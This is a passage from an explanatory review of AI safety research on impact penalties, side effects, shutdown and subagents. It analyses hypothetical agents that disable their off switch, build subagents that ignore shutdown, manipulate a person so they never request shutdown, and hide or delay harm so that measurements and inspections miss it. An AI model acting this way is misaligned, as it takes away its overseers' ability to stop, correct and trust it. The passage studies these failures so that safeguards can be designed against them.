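Krakovna and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the sushi restaurant, the room with the vase on a belt, and a room where a box blocks the way. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it can't restore the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty was therefore the same for moving the box aside as for jamming it into a corner, and the agent jammed it into the corner under all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise baseline, succeeded in all three rooms.

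In a further test with the inaction baseline, penalizing only losses let the agent disable its off switch, but penalizing gains as well did not. Krakovna and colleagues warn, however, that penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people want.

These experiments somewhat favored the penalties, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each room and kept the one with the best hidden score, which reflects what the designer wants. A designer who could compute that score for a real building would have little need for an impact penalty.

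### Paying the agent to leave later tasks possible

Relative reachability and attainable utility work fairly well in small environments, but their formulas rest largely on intuition about what a side effect is. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from why side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

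Their method adds a bonus to the agent's ordinary reward. In a world without chance, the bonus in state s is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · γ^(N_i(s))

The sum runs over possible future tasks, each with a goal state to reach. F(i) is the probability of task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it starting from s. The discount factor γ makes tasks that take more steps worth less, and an impossible task is worth 0. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

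Suppose γ is 0.9, and the two equally likely future tasks are putting flowers in a vase, three steps away, and sweeping the floor, two steps away. If the agent finishes its current task with the vase intact, the bonus is β times the average of 0.9³ and 0.9², or about 0.77β. If it has broken the vase, only the sweeping task contributes, and the bonus is β times half of 0.9², or about 0.41β. Breaking the vase reduces the bonus by about 0.36β.

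The bonus acts as a nonzero terminal value, and the agent can remain episode-bounded. The agent simulates the future tasks before its episode ends and never has to carry them out, so later events can't change its reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat every goal state as equally likely, so the designer doesn't have to list what the agent shouldn't break.

#### The sandwich

In this basic form, the method gives the agent an incentive to interfere. If somebody is about to eat a sandwich, every future task that needs the sandwich is about to become impossible, so the agent can protect its bonus by taking the sandwich away.

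Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere by removing the reward for the current task and leaving only the bonus. The incentive exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

They work through a case with two states, which can stand for a whole sandwich and an eaten one. By default, the first turns into the second and never turns back. The agent gains by preventing this whenever

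F(whole) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

With γ at 0.99, the agent takes the sandwich unless tasks that start from an eaten sandwich are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need a whole one. It therefore takes the sandwich if every goal is equally likely.

#### The reference agent

The correction introduces an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both agents then attempt each future task, and the real one gets its bonus only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the bonus for that task is

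γ^(max(n, n′))

Somebody eats the sandwich in the reference agent's world, so the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it. The real agent therefore earns nothing for that task, whether or not it takes the sandwich. The vase stays intact in the reference agent's world, so the real agent still loses its bonus if it breaks the vase.

The proof that this removes the incentive to interfere takes three steps, provided that chance plays no part:

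1. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so the bonus for a task is never more than γ^(n′).
2. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^(n′).
3. This holds for every task at every step, so no policy can earn a larger total bonus than the baseline policy.

Because of the maximum, an agent also gains nothing by becoming faster or more powerful than the reference agent. If the reference agent needs five steps and the real one needs two, the bonus is still γ⁵. However, the method counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic environments it gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so the earlier tests suggest that it would not stop an agent from disabling its off switch.

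Random events make the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. Doing both requires knowing what the person would have done on that occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues admit it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

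#### The gridworld results

The researchers compared the bonus with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. Besides the sushi restaurant, they used a room with a vase on the shortest path, the room with the box, and two rooms where boxes stood between the agent and two or three coins. Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so even a careful agent has to do something irreversible. For each method, they chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task.

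The figures are the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Neural estimate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
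| Neural estimate with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent gave up its whole bonus as soon as it had to collect a coin, so it then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent walked around them. With the exact calculation, the reference agent removed interference without making anything else worse.

The exact method ran out of memory in a room with three coins. A small neural network could estimate the bonus there, and it prevented about two-thirds of the side effects. That reduction is useful for a vacuum cleaner, but it isn't enough protection against an agent that could do something catastrophic.

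#### When undoing is the right thing to do

The reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode, so the method uses the ordinary inaction baseline and allows offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues chose this deliberately. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Anyone would want the agent to close the door, even though this undoes one of its own actions.

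With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no incentive to close the door. Even if it looks ahead and is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards, because once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing.

The agent therefore has to close the door but leave the rescued vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is intact, rather than only for lifting it, it loses more reward by putting the vase back than it avoids in penalties.

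Lindner and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting could also make the agent ignore other damage. The agent would also keep receiving reward after finishing the task, giving it a new reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. The shutdown objection is weaker for an episode-bounded agent because the extra reward stops when the episode ends, but the agent could still resist an operator who tried to stop it earlier.

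### What can everyone else still do?

In the versions researchers tested, all these measures track what the agent itself can still do. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) observe in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that a tall robot could put a tool on a high shelf without limiting itself, while shorter people could no longer use the tool.

They work in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using an explicit list of facts about the world. Their program also takes a list of other agents and the goals those agents might have. It looks for a plan with the lowest total of

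weight × (1 if the plan makes a previously possible goal impossible, 0 otherwise)

added over every agent and goal on the list. If the weights are the probabilities that each agent will act next with each goal, the best plan has the lowest chance of blocking whoever comes next.

In the paper's main example, an oily truck drives across a grid to a factory. Animals can't enter any square it has touched. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal.

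Klassen and colleagues compared this with a plan that changes as few facts as possible. In the truck example, the ordinary plan caused 17 incidental changes and blocked three goals. The plan with the fewest changes caused 13 and still blocked all three. In one problem based on painting floor tiles, minimising changes reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. A plan that makes fewer changes can therefore be worse for other people if those changes block their goals.

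The better plans took longer to find. Planning time for the truck rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds, because the program has to solve every other agent's problem as well as its own.

This method comes closest of those here to penalizing the agent for an unfinished commitment. If the planner's list includes the families who left deposits with the baker, and its model includes the other bakers' order deadlines, closing on Friday blocks a goal for every family.

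Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting the goals on its list might disrupt goals that nobody listed. They also assume that the others act only after the agent has finished, and they consider only the next goal, not a series of later ones.

### Larger worlds and the size of the charge

Relative reachability quickly becomes impractical to compute. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that a naive calculation grows with the square of the number of states. A pump room with ten gauges, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states and therefore 10²⁰ pairs of states to check. Attainable utility avoids this by learning about a limited number of goals.

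*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tried simple penalties in a larger simulated world, where agents create or remove patterns while other patterns stay still or change at random. The penalty almost always reduced the agent's performance on its task, and no penalty weight was clearly best. On one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit and did not make the agent any safer.

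This makes choosing the weight a practical problem. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In their tests, the agent never reached its goal when the weight was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty for finishing was greater than the reward.

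Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range of weights may be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice, because some of the harm may be long-term and visible only to the agent.

A wide range of weights works for the pump. Maintenance prevents all the wear, so even a very high weight causes no problems. If running the pump caused some wear even with maintenance, a high enough weight would make the agent leave it off.

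### Can a measure of impact do without human values?

Impact penalties were originally attractive because designers could write one without first working out what people care about. The most serious objection is that designers can't skip that step, because a measure that ignores values gives the same penalty to harmless and terrible changes of the same size, so a designer has to permit both or forbid both.

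Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose controller loses reward for each kilogram of waste. Suppose two reactions each earn 10, but one releases 1 kg of poison and the other releases 3 kg of oxygen. At a charge of w per kilogram, the poisonous reaction returns 10 − w and the harmless one returns 10 − 3w. The controller prefers the poisonous reaction at every positive charge below 10 and shuts the plant above 10, so no charge makes it choose the harmless one. A controller would also have a reason not to use a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, because doing so changes the environment too.

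Defenders might reply that kilograms are a crude measure. In a 2017 proposal that Naiff and Goel review, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagined describing the world with billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A low-impact agent should leave nearly all of them as they would have been. But somebody still has to choose the features. Armstrong later pointed out that an AI's actions might unbalance the Earth slightly, enough to move the planets far from their expected orbits within a billion years. If the measure counted displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

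Turner and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence on the other side. The agents' auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet the agents avoided the side effects, including those involving the crate and the person. In one set of runs, five random goals were enough. This works because damage usually interferes with many goals at once, so even an arbitrary sample will include some that it affects.

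That finding is real, but a gridworld contains little besides the things its designers care about. A random goal in a room with one crate will almost always depend on where the crate is, while most random goals in a city would concern details that matter to nobody. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals would work in more realistic settings if they were somewhat relevant to the task, but choosing relevant goals requires some judgement about what matters.

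Krakovna has largely conceded the point. On AXRP she said that a measure free of human values probably won't be useful, and credited the argument to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. But she doesn't think this defeats the approach. Designers can include human preferences in how the agent describes the world, or in the weights on the options it should preserve. In the chemical plant, they could penalize poison more heavily than oxygen.

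Designers might instead try to teach the agent human values in general and drop the penalty. Krakovna was unsure whether this would be better, but suggested that a separate term for low impact would make the agent's objective easier for people to interpret. An inspector could at least see how heavily the objective penalizes breaking things.

Naiff and Goel offer stronger reasons. The measure has to be accurate only for small changes, as long as it steers the agent away from large ones. Overestimating impact is also a safer error than underestimating it, because it only makes the agent too cautious. And people who disagree completely about whether an action is good may still agree that it is a big one. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

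For cases where people disagree about impact too, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest rating anyone gives. This would protect people whose concerns the designer had overlooked, such as the shorter people who can't reach the shelf. But it would also give each person something close to a veto. For example, if one tenant rated the hum of a water pump as catastrophic, the agent would leave the whole building without water.

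## Can an agent be made to build only things that will stop?

To shut down everything an agent has built, an operator first has to know what that includes. Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement is that an agent should create only subagents that obey shutdown commands. Applying it depends on telling subagents apart from everything else an agent sets in motion, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can do this.

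*The subagent problem is really hard* treats the off button as the easy part and subagents as the hard part. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to pass its task to a second program, and doing so also gets around other restrictions. An agent limited to a certain number of computer cycles can use a few to start a program with no such limit. A program in a sealed box can stay there while it plans for an unconfined copy of itself.

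### A copy, a company, an employee and a boulder

Suppose an agent copies its own program to another computer, founds a company, hires an employee and sets a boulder rolling down a hill. All four may carry on after an operator switches the agent off. Most people would call the copy a subagent but not the boulder, and would be unsure about the company and the employee. Armstrong's doubtful cases include an idea that spreads through the population, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

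The best definition of a subagent he has found is an intelligence that plans and reacts. If something diverts a natural event that ought to have a large effect, such as a meteor heading for Earth, a subagent is probably at work. This separates the copy, which would try to divert the meteor, from the boulder, which would keep rolling. But an agent that knew the definition could program its copy not to react in the way it describes. The definition also doesn't show whose intelligence has been detected, because the company and the employee would react to the meteor even if the agent had never dealt with them.

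Armstrong also considers a rule that the agent must have little influence on the world if somebody stops the agent. The copy can satisfy this rule by reversing the agent's earlier influence once the agent is gone. A rule meant to exclude powerful subagents would then give the agent a reason to build one. The boulder breaks the rule although it isn't an agent. An employee who goes home when the wages stop might comply with the rule, even after months of doing whatever the agent asked.

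His third attempt measures how much information a creation processes. An agent wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The agent is about to go to sleep, and a loudspeaker will announce the right door a few seconds later. If the agent programs a robot to open a door at random, the chance of success is 1%. If the robot listens to the announcement, the chance is 100%. The difference indicates how much information the robot itself processes.

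The boulder would score near the bottom of this scale, but both the copy and the employee would score near the top, so the score still doesn't show who is working for whom. It is also a poor measure of danger. Armstrong adds a guard who blocks the robot's way. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while an unarmed robot has to talk its way past, which takes far more processing. Armstrong expected this approach to fail without some addition.

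Armstrong lists four things designers could try to limit instead: the existence of subagents, their creation, their influence and their independence. Designers could try to prevent subagents from existing by requiring the agent to leave no detectable trace, since a subagent would be a trace. They could try to prevent their creation by restricting the agent to a fixed set of outputs, much as Boxed Myopic AI can only print text, although an operator might still turn that text into a program. Impact penalties are meant to limit influence. Limiting independence means keeping subagents loyal to the original agent, so that if its goal were to die, they would all die too. That would require a precise definition of dying, which Armstrong said nobody had. Most later proposals are meant to limit independence.

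### Planning for both positions of the button

Utility indifference fails on subagents because it compensates the agent for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown. Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt analyse, removes the compensation. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(button not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(button pressed)]

U_N scores normal work and U_S scores shutdown, as before. "Do" means the agent evaluates its plan as if something unrelated to its actions had set the button's position. It prepares for both positions, however likely each one is.

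In the construction example, the agent builds machines that obey the button because they score 99.99 + 0, while machines that ignore it score 100 − 1,000,000, or −999,900. The agent also gains nothing from building a mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Under utility indifference, an unpressed button was evidence of heads. Here the agent imagines the button unpressed whichever way the coin lands, so normal work is worth 5 with or without the arm.

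The choice still depends on how heavily designers weigh a clean shutdown. If runaway machines cost only 0.005, the agent would build them.

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together guarantee that the agent does people no harm on average:

1. *Obedience*: if a person asks for shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
2. *Vigilance*: the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse.
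3. *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not itself leave people worse off on average.

The third condition covers some unfinished commitments. An agent that had made itself indispensable to a hospital could obey every order and still be practically impossible to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference meets all three conditions if some obedient policy exists and the best policy already satisfies vigilance and caution once the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. Suppose normal work always scores between −100 and 100, and a policy has a 1% chance of leaving some subagent running after a shutdown request. A penalty above 20,000 brings that policy's expected score below −100, so any obedient policy beats it. The agent therefore avoids creating subagents that would ignore a shutdown request. Unlike utility indifference, causal indifference needs only one course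 of action that keeps obedience possible.

The weak point is the assumption about vigilance, because subagents that would obey every shutdown request are little help if the person never makes one. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent can manipulate a person into not asking for shutdown. Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to influence the request or to keep the person well informed, and in this case manipulation brings a small reward of its own. The agent therefore manipulates the person, whose expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 for an immediate shutdown.

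Carey and Everitt respond with an algorithm that imposes the three conditions as constraints. It works by construction, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on what the person really values. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who could specify those values could simply have the agent pursue them.

Some researchers think a version of the older method can work. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proves that it works in a large set of simulated worlds without hostile forces. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected after a quick reading that the layer's correction cancels everything to do with shutdown until somebody presses the button, so the agent would have no reason to make its successors stoppable. A defender replied that Holtman's simulated agent could have created shutdown-resistant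 successors but didn't. The defender also described the agent as indifferent between stoppable and shutdown-resistant subagents, and the construction example showed that indifference gives little protection.

### Two components that must agree

Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed building the agent from two components. One maximises normal utility as if the button were certain to stay unpressed, and the other maximises shutdown utility as if it were certain to be pressed. At each step, both have to approve an action, or the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

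The shutdown component is certain that the button will be pressed, and the other component is certain that it won't be, so they can agree that whichever turns out to be right will take full control. Until then, either can veto an action that it ranks below the default. The shutdown component vetoes creating a subagent that would ignore the button, because it ranks this far below doing nothing. The agent may still create a subagent with no interest in shutdown if this leaves the shutdown component no worse off.

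Wentworth and Lorell argue for these claims informally, without proving them. They are least sure that the agent would never manipulate the button. They also leave open how to choose a default action. If the shutdown component rates doing nothing as perfect, it will veto every machine, even those that obey the button, because there is always a slight chance that the brakes will fail.

One commenter found a bargain that both components might accept. The agent creates a subagent that checks the button once, in the first round, and then permanently serves whichever component the result favors. Each component expects the result to favor it. But the button probably won't be pressed that early, in which case the subagent does normal work forever and ignores every later press. Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many time steps seems to block this by adding a component for each moment at which somebody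 might first press the button. The component that expects a press at step 50 would veto a subagent that stopped checking after step 1.

A harder problem is that neither component has a reason to keep the button within anyone's reach, because both act as if its state had nothing to do with people. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that an agent of this kind wouldn't care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect. Taylor made the related point that the agent would bet heavily that the button's state had nothing to do with whether a human pressed it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better.

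### No preference about when shutdown comes

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to cause or prevent a press of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value. He proposes dropping one of those conditions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

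A *trajectory* is everything that happens to an agent until its shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer ten paperclips to five if it runs for the same time in both cases. If the lengths differ, it has no preference, which Thornley defines as choosing between them at random. He proves that the agent will never give up anything it values to make one length more likely than another, given some further conditions that he expects any competent agent to meet.

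In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist an attempt to shut it down at step 2:

| Choice | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip for both times.

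The theorem is about the agent's own shutdown. Thornley concedes it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents. An agent might build helpers simply to make more paperclips, and those helpers might resist shutdown.

He replies first that an exact copy of the agent inherits its lack of preference, and that exact copies are easy to make because copying an AI model only means copying a long list of numbers. A helper that was just as capable but resisted shutdown would probably need new training, and the agent would then have the same trouble controlling its creation that people have with theirs. He also replies that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown won't give anything up to hide its helpers either, so people should be able to spot them.

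The argument about copies is convincing for helpers as sophisticated as the agent, but most of what an agent leaves running is much simpler. A script that orders stamps every morning has no preferences to inherit and needs no training. Even an exact copy inherits only a willingness to be shut down, so it keeps running if an operator stops the original without knowing the copy exists.

The agent may also have a reason to build helpers that outlast it. If its preferences count paperclips made after its own shutdown, it would prefer a trajectory that ends at step 2 with a helper still working to one that ends at step 2 without. It isn't giving anything up to change the length of its own trajectory, so the theorem doesn't rule this out. An episode-bounded agent has the same reason, but only until its episode ends.

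### Values that every new program inherits

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes inheritance part of the design. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch as usable as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation.
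5. Do the task.

The weights have to differ enough that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on the safety terms. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 can be enough for a single step. An agent that acts without approval then scores at most −10 + 6 + 1, or −3. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1, or −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. Waiting therefore always scores higher than acting without approval, and similar comparisons rule out lying and unnecessary impact.

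For longer tasks, Nayebi adds a "spawn" action that starts a new program, and a list of every running subagent. An agent counts as corrigible only if each program it spawns is corrigible too. The theorem for longer tasks meets this condition by defining "spawn" so that each new program receives the same five terms. The subagents are therefore corrigible by definition, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent free to write any program would choose a corrigible one.

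That is a reasonable design if "spawn" is the only way to create anything. But Nayebi's examples of permitted actions also include "write" and "move". An agent could write a script that another computer later runs, or push a boulder, without using "spawn". The impact term might discourage these actions, but the inheritance rule wouldn't apply to them.

The theorem has other limits. A better choice now could in principle lead to much worse scores later, so the weights have to be large enough to rule this out. Raising the first weight by 1 adds 2 to the agent's immediate reason to wait but, with a discount factor of 0.9, also adds 18 to the possible later loss. Nayebi shows that larger weights alone are enough only when the discount factor is below a half, and in some cases below a third. At higher discount factors, designers have to cap the rewards.

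Errors in what the agent has learned also add up. The bound on the chance of failure includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, this is about 17 when γ is 0.9 and about 73,000 when γ is 0.3. The low discount factors that let the weights work alone therefore require extremely accurate learning. In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

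#### What nobody can check, and what somebody can

Nayebi also asks what happens if an attacker overwrites the five terms. Somebody would then have to inspect an unfamiliar program and decide whether it could ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no general method can do this, in three steps:

1. Suppose a checker could always give the right answer.
2. Take any computer program P, and build an agent that runs P and misbehaves only if P finishes.
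3. The checker's verdict on the agent would reveal whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every P.

The proof shows that no inspector can always judge correctly whether a program built by an agent will stop. But it covers every possible program over unlimited time, and most stamp-ordering scripts are easy to read. An inspector can still approve simple programs and reject the rest.

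Checking whether an agent is safe is also much easier over a fixed number of steps. An inspector runs the agent in a simulator many times and counts how often it misbehaves. Nayebi proves that this takes a manageable amount of time and can keep the agent's code private, because the inspector learns only whether the agent is safe.

However, the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter, although Nayebi defines a safe agent as one that never misbehaves within the fixed number of steps. An agent that misbehaved in 1% of runs would usually pass. Even without the random noise that protects privacy, an inspector would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

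A check over a fixed number of steps doesn't cover what happens afterward. If an inspector simulates a ten-step episode, a script that starts at step 11 passes. Inspecting for longer would help, and so would a lease, under which every program the agent creates stops after 100 steps unless a person renews it. Checking those 100 steps would then cover everything the program does before its first renewal.

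### Is this a corrigibility problem at all?

Rubi Hudson, an AI alignment researcher, thinks these proposals combine two problems that are easier to solve separately. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson argues that corrigibility should mean only that an agent doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goal. Hudson calls this property "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't easily express it. Designers can, however, put the requirement to build only stoppable subagents directly into the agent's ordinary goal.

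Hudson agrees that a corrigible agent creating an incorrigible one would be disastrous, but points out that so would starting a nuclear war or steering a huge asteroid into Earth. Those are considered failures of *safe exploration* (avoiding drastic and irreversible actions), not of corrigibility. An agent whose ordinary goal favoured small and reversible changes would avoid all three. Designers could then return to simpler methods of preventing resistance, including Thornley's and short horizons.

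This fits the construction example well, since a small penalty in the agent's goal would change its choice. But it makes the protection depend on the goal, which is the part programmers are least sure of. If the goal undervalues stoppable machines, the agent will build machines that can't be stopped before anyone notices. Hudson also admits that no goal yet reliably favours small, reversible changes.

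Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, uses "anti-natural" differently, to describe goals that require ways of thinking that work against general competence. He also disputes how much depends on final outcomes. He points out that developers can train a robot to do backflips even though its final state doesn't show how many it has done. Hudson replies that such training teaches only some kinds of backflip, while a rule against manipulation has to cover every kind of manipulation. The same problem applies to subagents, since training an agent not to leave scripts running is probably feasible but may not stop it from founding a company.

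### Which processes are the agent's own?

All these designs need a way to decide which processes belong to the agent. An online entry on the *shutdown problem* describes a goal that is best met when the agent is safely suspended to disk and no hidden copy keeps running elsewhere. Carey and Everitt note that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown. They write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, a standard that would also cover the boulder's effects.

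A practical test might be based on permissions rather than intelligence. A process would count as the agent's own if it runs on an account, a payment or a password that the agent supplied. This would cover the stamp-ordering scripts, a copy on the operator's own servers, and a company for as long as the agent pays its bills. It would also cover the employee, as someone to notify but not to switch off. It would not cover the boulder or a copy on a stranger's computer.

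Researchers could check such a test by rewarding capable agents for keeping a task going after shutdown and seeing whether the agents can create something the test misses. If they usually can't, the theorems about created agents would apply to real systems. If they can, designers would have to limit what agents can create, or how much influence it has. Nayebi's result means no test can classify every program correctly, so a safe test would have to reject any program it couldn't classify. The test's value would then depend on how many useful programs it rejected.

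## Does a penalty on the final state catch harm that comes later or through another agent?

Designers who can't tell which processes belong to an agent can try penalizing it for results instead. An impact penalty could apply whether a script, a company or a boulder did the damage, as long as the damage affects whatever the penalty measures. But the penalty may miss damage that happens after the measurement. It may also miss damage done by something else if it measures only what the agent itself can do.

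### Wear that the gauges miss

Suppose the pump wears inside a sealed bearing. The agent still runs the pump for ten steps and earns 1 for each step of maintenance or 1.5 for each step it skips. But the gauges now show no wear until step 12, when all of it appears. The designer subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for each unit of wear on the gauges at step 10. An agent that always skips has ten units of hidden wear by then but loses nothing, so it earns 15, compared with 10 for an agent that always maintains the pump. Raising the penalty per unit doesn't help, because the gauges show no wear at step 10.

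An *inaction rollout*, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing more, can restore the penalty. At step 10, the designer's software simulates five more steps with the agent idle, once for the actual pump and once for an unworn one, and compares the gauges at step 15. The actual pump's gauge shows ten units of wear and the other shows none. Always skipping maintenance now returns 15 − 10, or 5, so the agent maintains the pump. A one-step rollout would have ended at step 11, before the gauge showed any wear.

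As with the bonus for future tasks, the agent can remain episode-bounded because its penalty depends on a prediction of what happens after the episode. The simulation that makes this prediction has the same role as the overseer's foresight in MONA.

Penalties that compare each action with doing nothing for one step can also miss delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing on that step would not have saved it, so it also breaks in the baseline and the agent is never penalized.

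Turner and colleagues work through a case where the delayed effect is the agent's own shutdown. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor γ. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it can collect

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, and Turner and colleagues give this option a value of γ/(1 − γ), or 99. The one-step comparison therefore charges the agent only 1 for preventing its own shutdown.

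In a rollout, the agent also stays idle at step 2, so it shuts down and can get no more reward. The penalty is the difference between 100 and 0, which is 100. The one-step penalty was small because, in that comparison, the agent did nothing once and then did whatever best served the auxiliary goal, which was to disable the switch one step later.

In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, the agents that left their off switch alone had run a model forward to step 9. An agent that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that it could never reach its goal. This is good evidence that running a model forward helps, although the delay was only two steps. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, still uses the comparison with a single idle step.

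### A measurement date the agent can plan around

Measuring harm at a fixed time can give an agent a reason to postpone it. Without a penalty, the pump agent has no preference about whether the wear appears at step 12 or step 16. With a penalty for wear visible at step 15, it gains by making the wear appear later. If a sealant reduced the return by 0.1 and hid the wear until step 16, skipping all maintenance and using the sealant would return 14.9. The agent would use the sealant as long as it reduced the return by less than 5, and the owner would still get ten units of wear, with less warning.

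Armstrong's early proposal *Reduced impact AI* assesses the penalty at a fixed date 50 years ahead. In its main example, an AI supplies the coordinates for a laser that will destroy an approaching comet, and is supposed to have no other effect. The penalty depends on how easily a far more powerful version of the AI, examining the world on that date, could tell that the original had ever run. The coordinates and their consequences are exempt.

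A commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate all the art, engineering and people of those years, and catch the light that had already left the solar system. The discussion then turned to whether the AI could hide the Earth inside a dust cloud made from the comet.

The AI could also influence the world in ways that leave no trace at year 50 but matter later. The commenter suggested a second measurement at year 60, and Armstrong suggested covering the whole interval between the two dates. Either change would make cheating harder, but effects that first appear after year 60 would still go unmeasured.

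Krakovna and colleagues avoid a single date by counting every future step of the rollout, with less weight on later ones. They replace the value of a state with

(1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where V_k is the value k steps into the rollout. If a lasting harm begins n steps from now, it counts γⁿ times as much as one that begins immediately. On average, this gives the same result as choosing the measurement date at random, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

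The same weighting can apply to the pump's gauges. The table shows the agent's total return with a penalty of 1 per unit of wear. The last row also applies a discount factor of 0.9.

| When the penalty measures wear | Always maintain | Always skip | Always skip and use sealant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 10 | 10 | 15 | 14.9 |
| At step 15 of a rollout | 10 | 5 | 14.9 |
| At every later step, discounted | 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

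With the discounted measure, the agent maintains the pump. Postponing the wear still reduces the penalty but no longer eliminates it. If the sealant lasted one more step, the return in the last column would rise to 10.1 and the agent would go back to skipping maintenance. A higher penalty would deter it from using that sealant, but not from using one that lasted long enough.

### A jump without a landing

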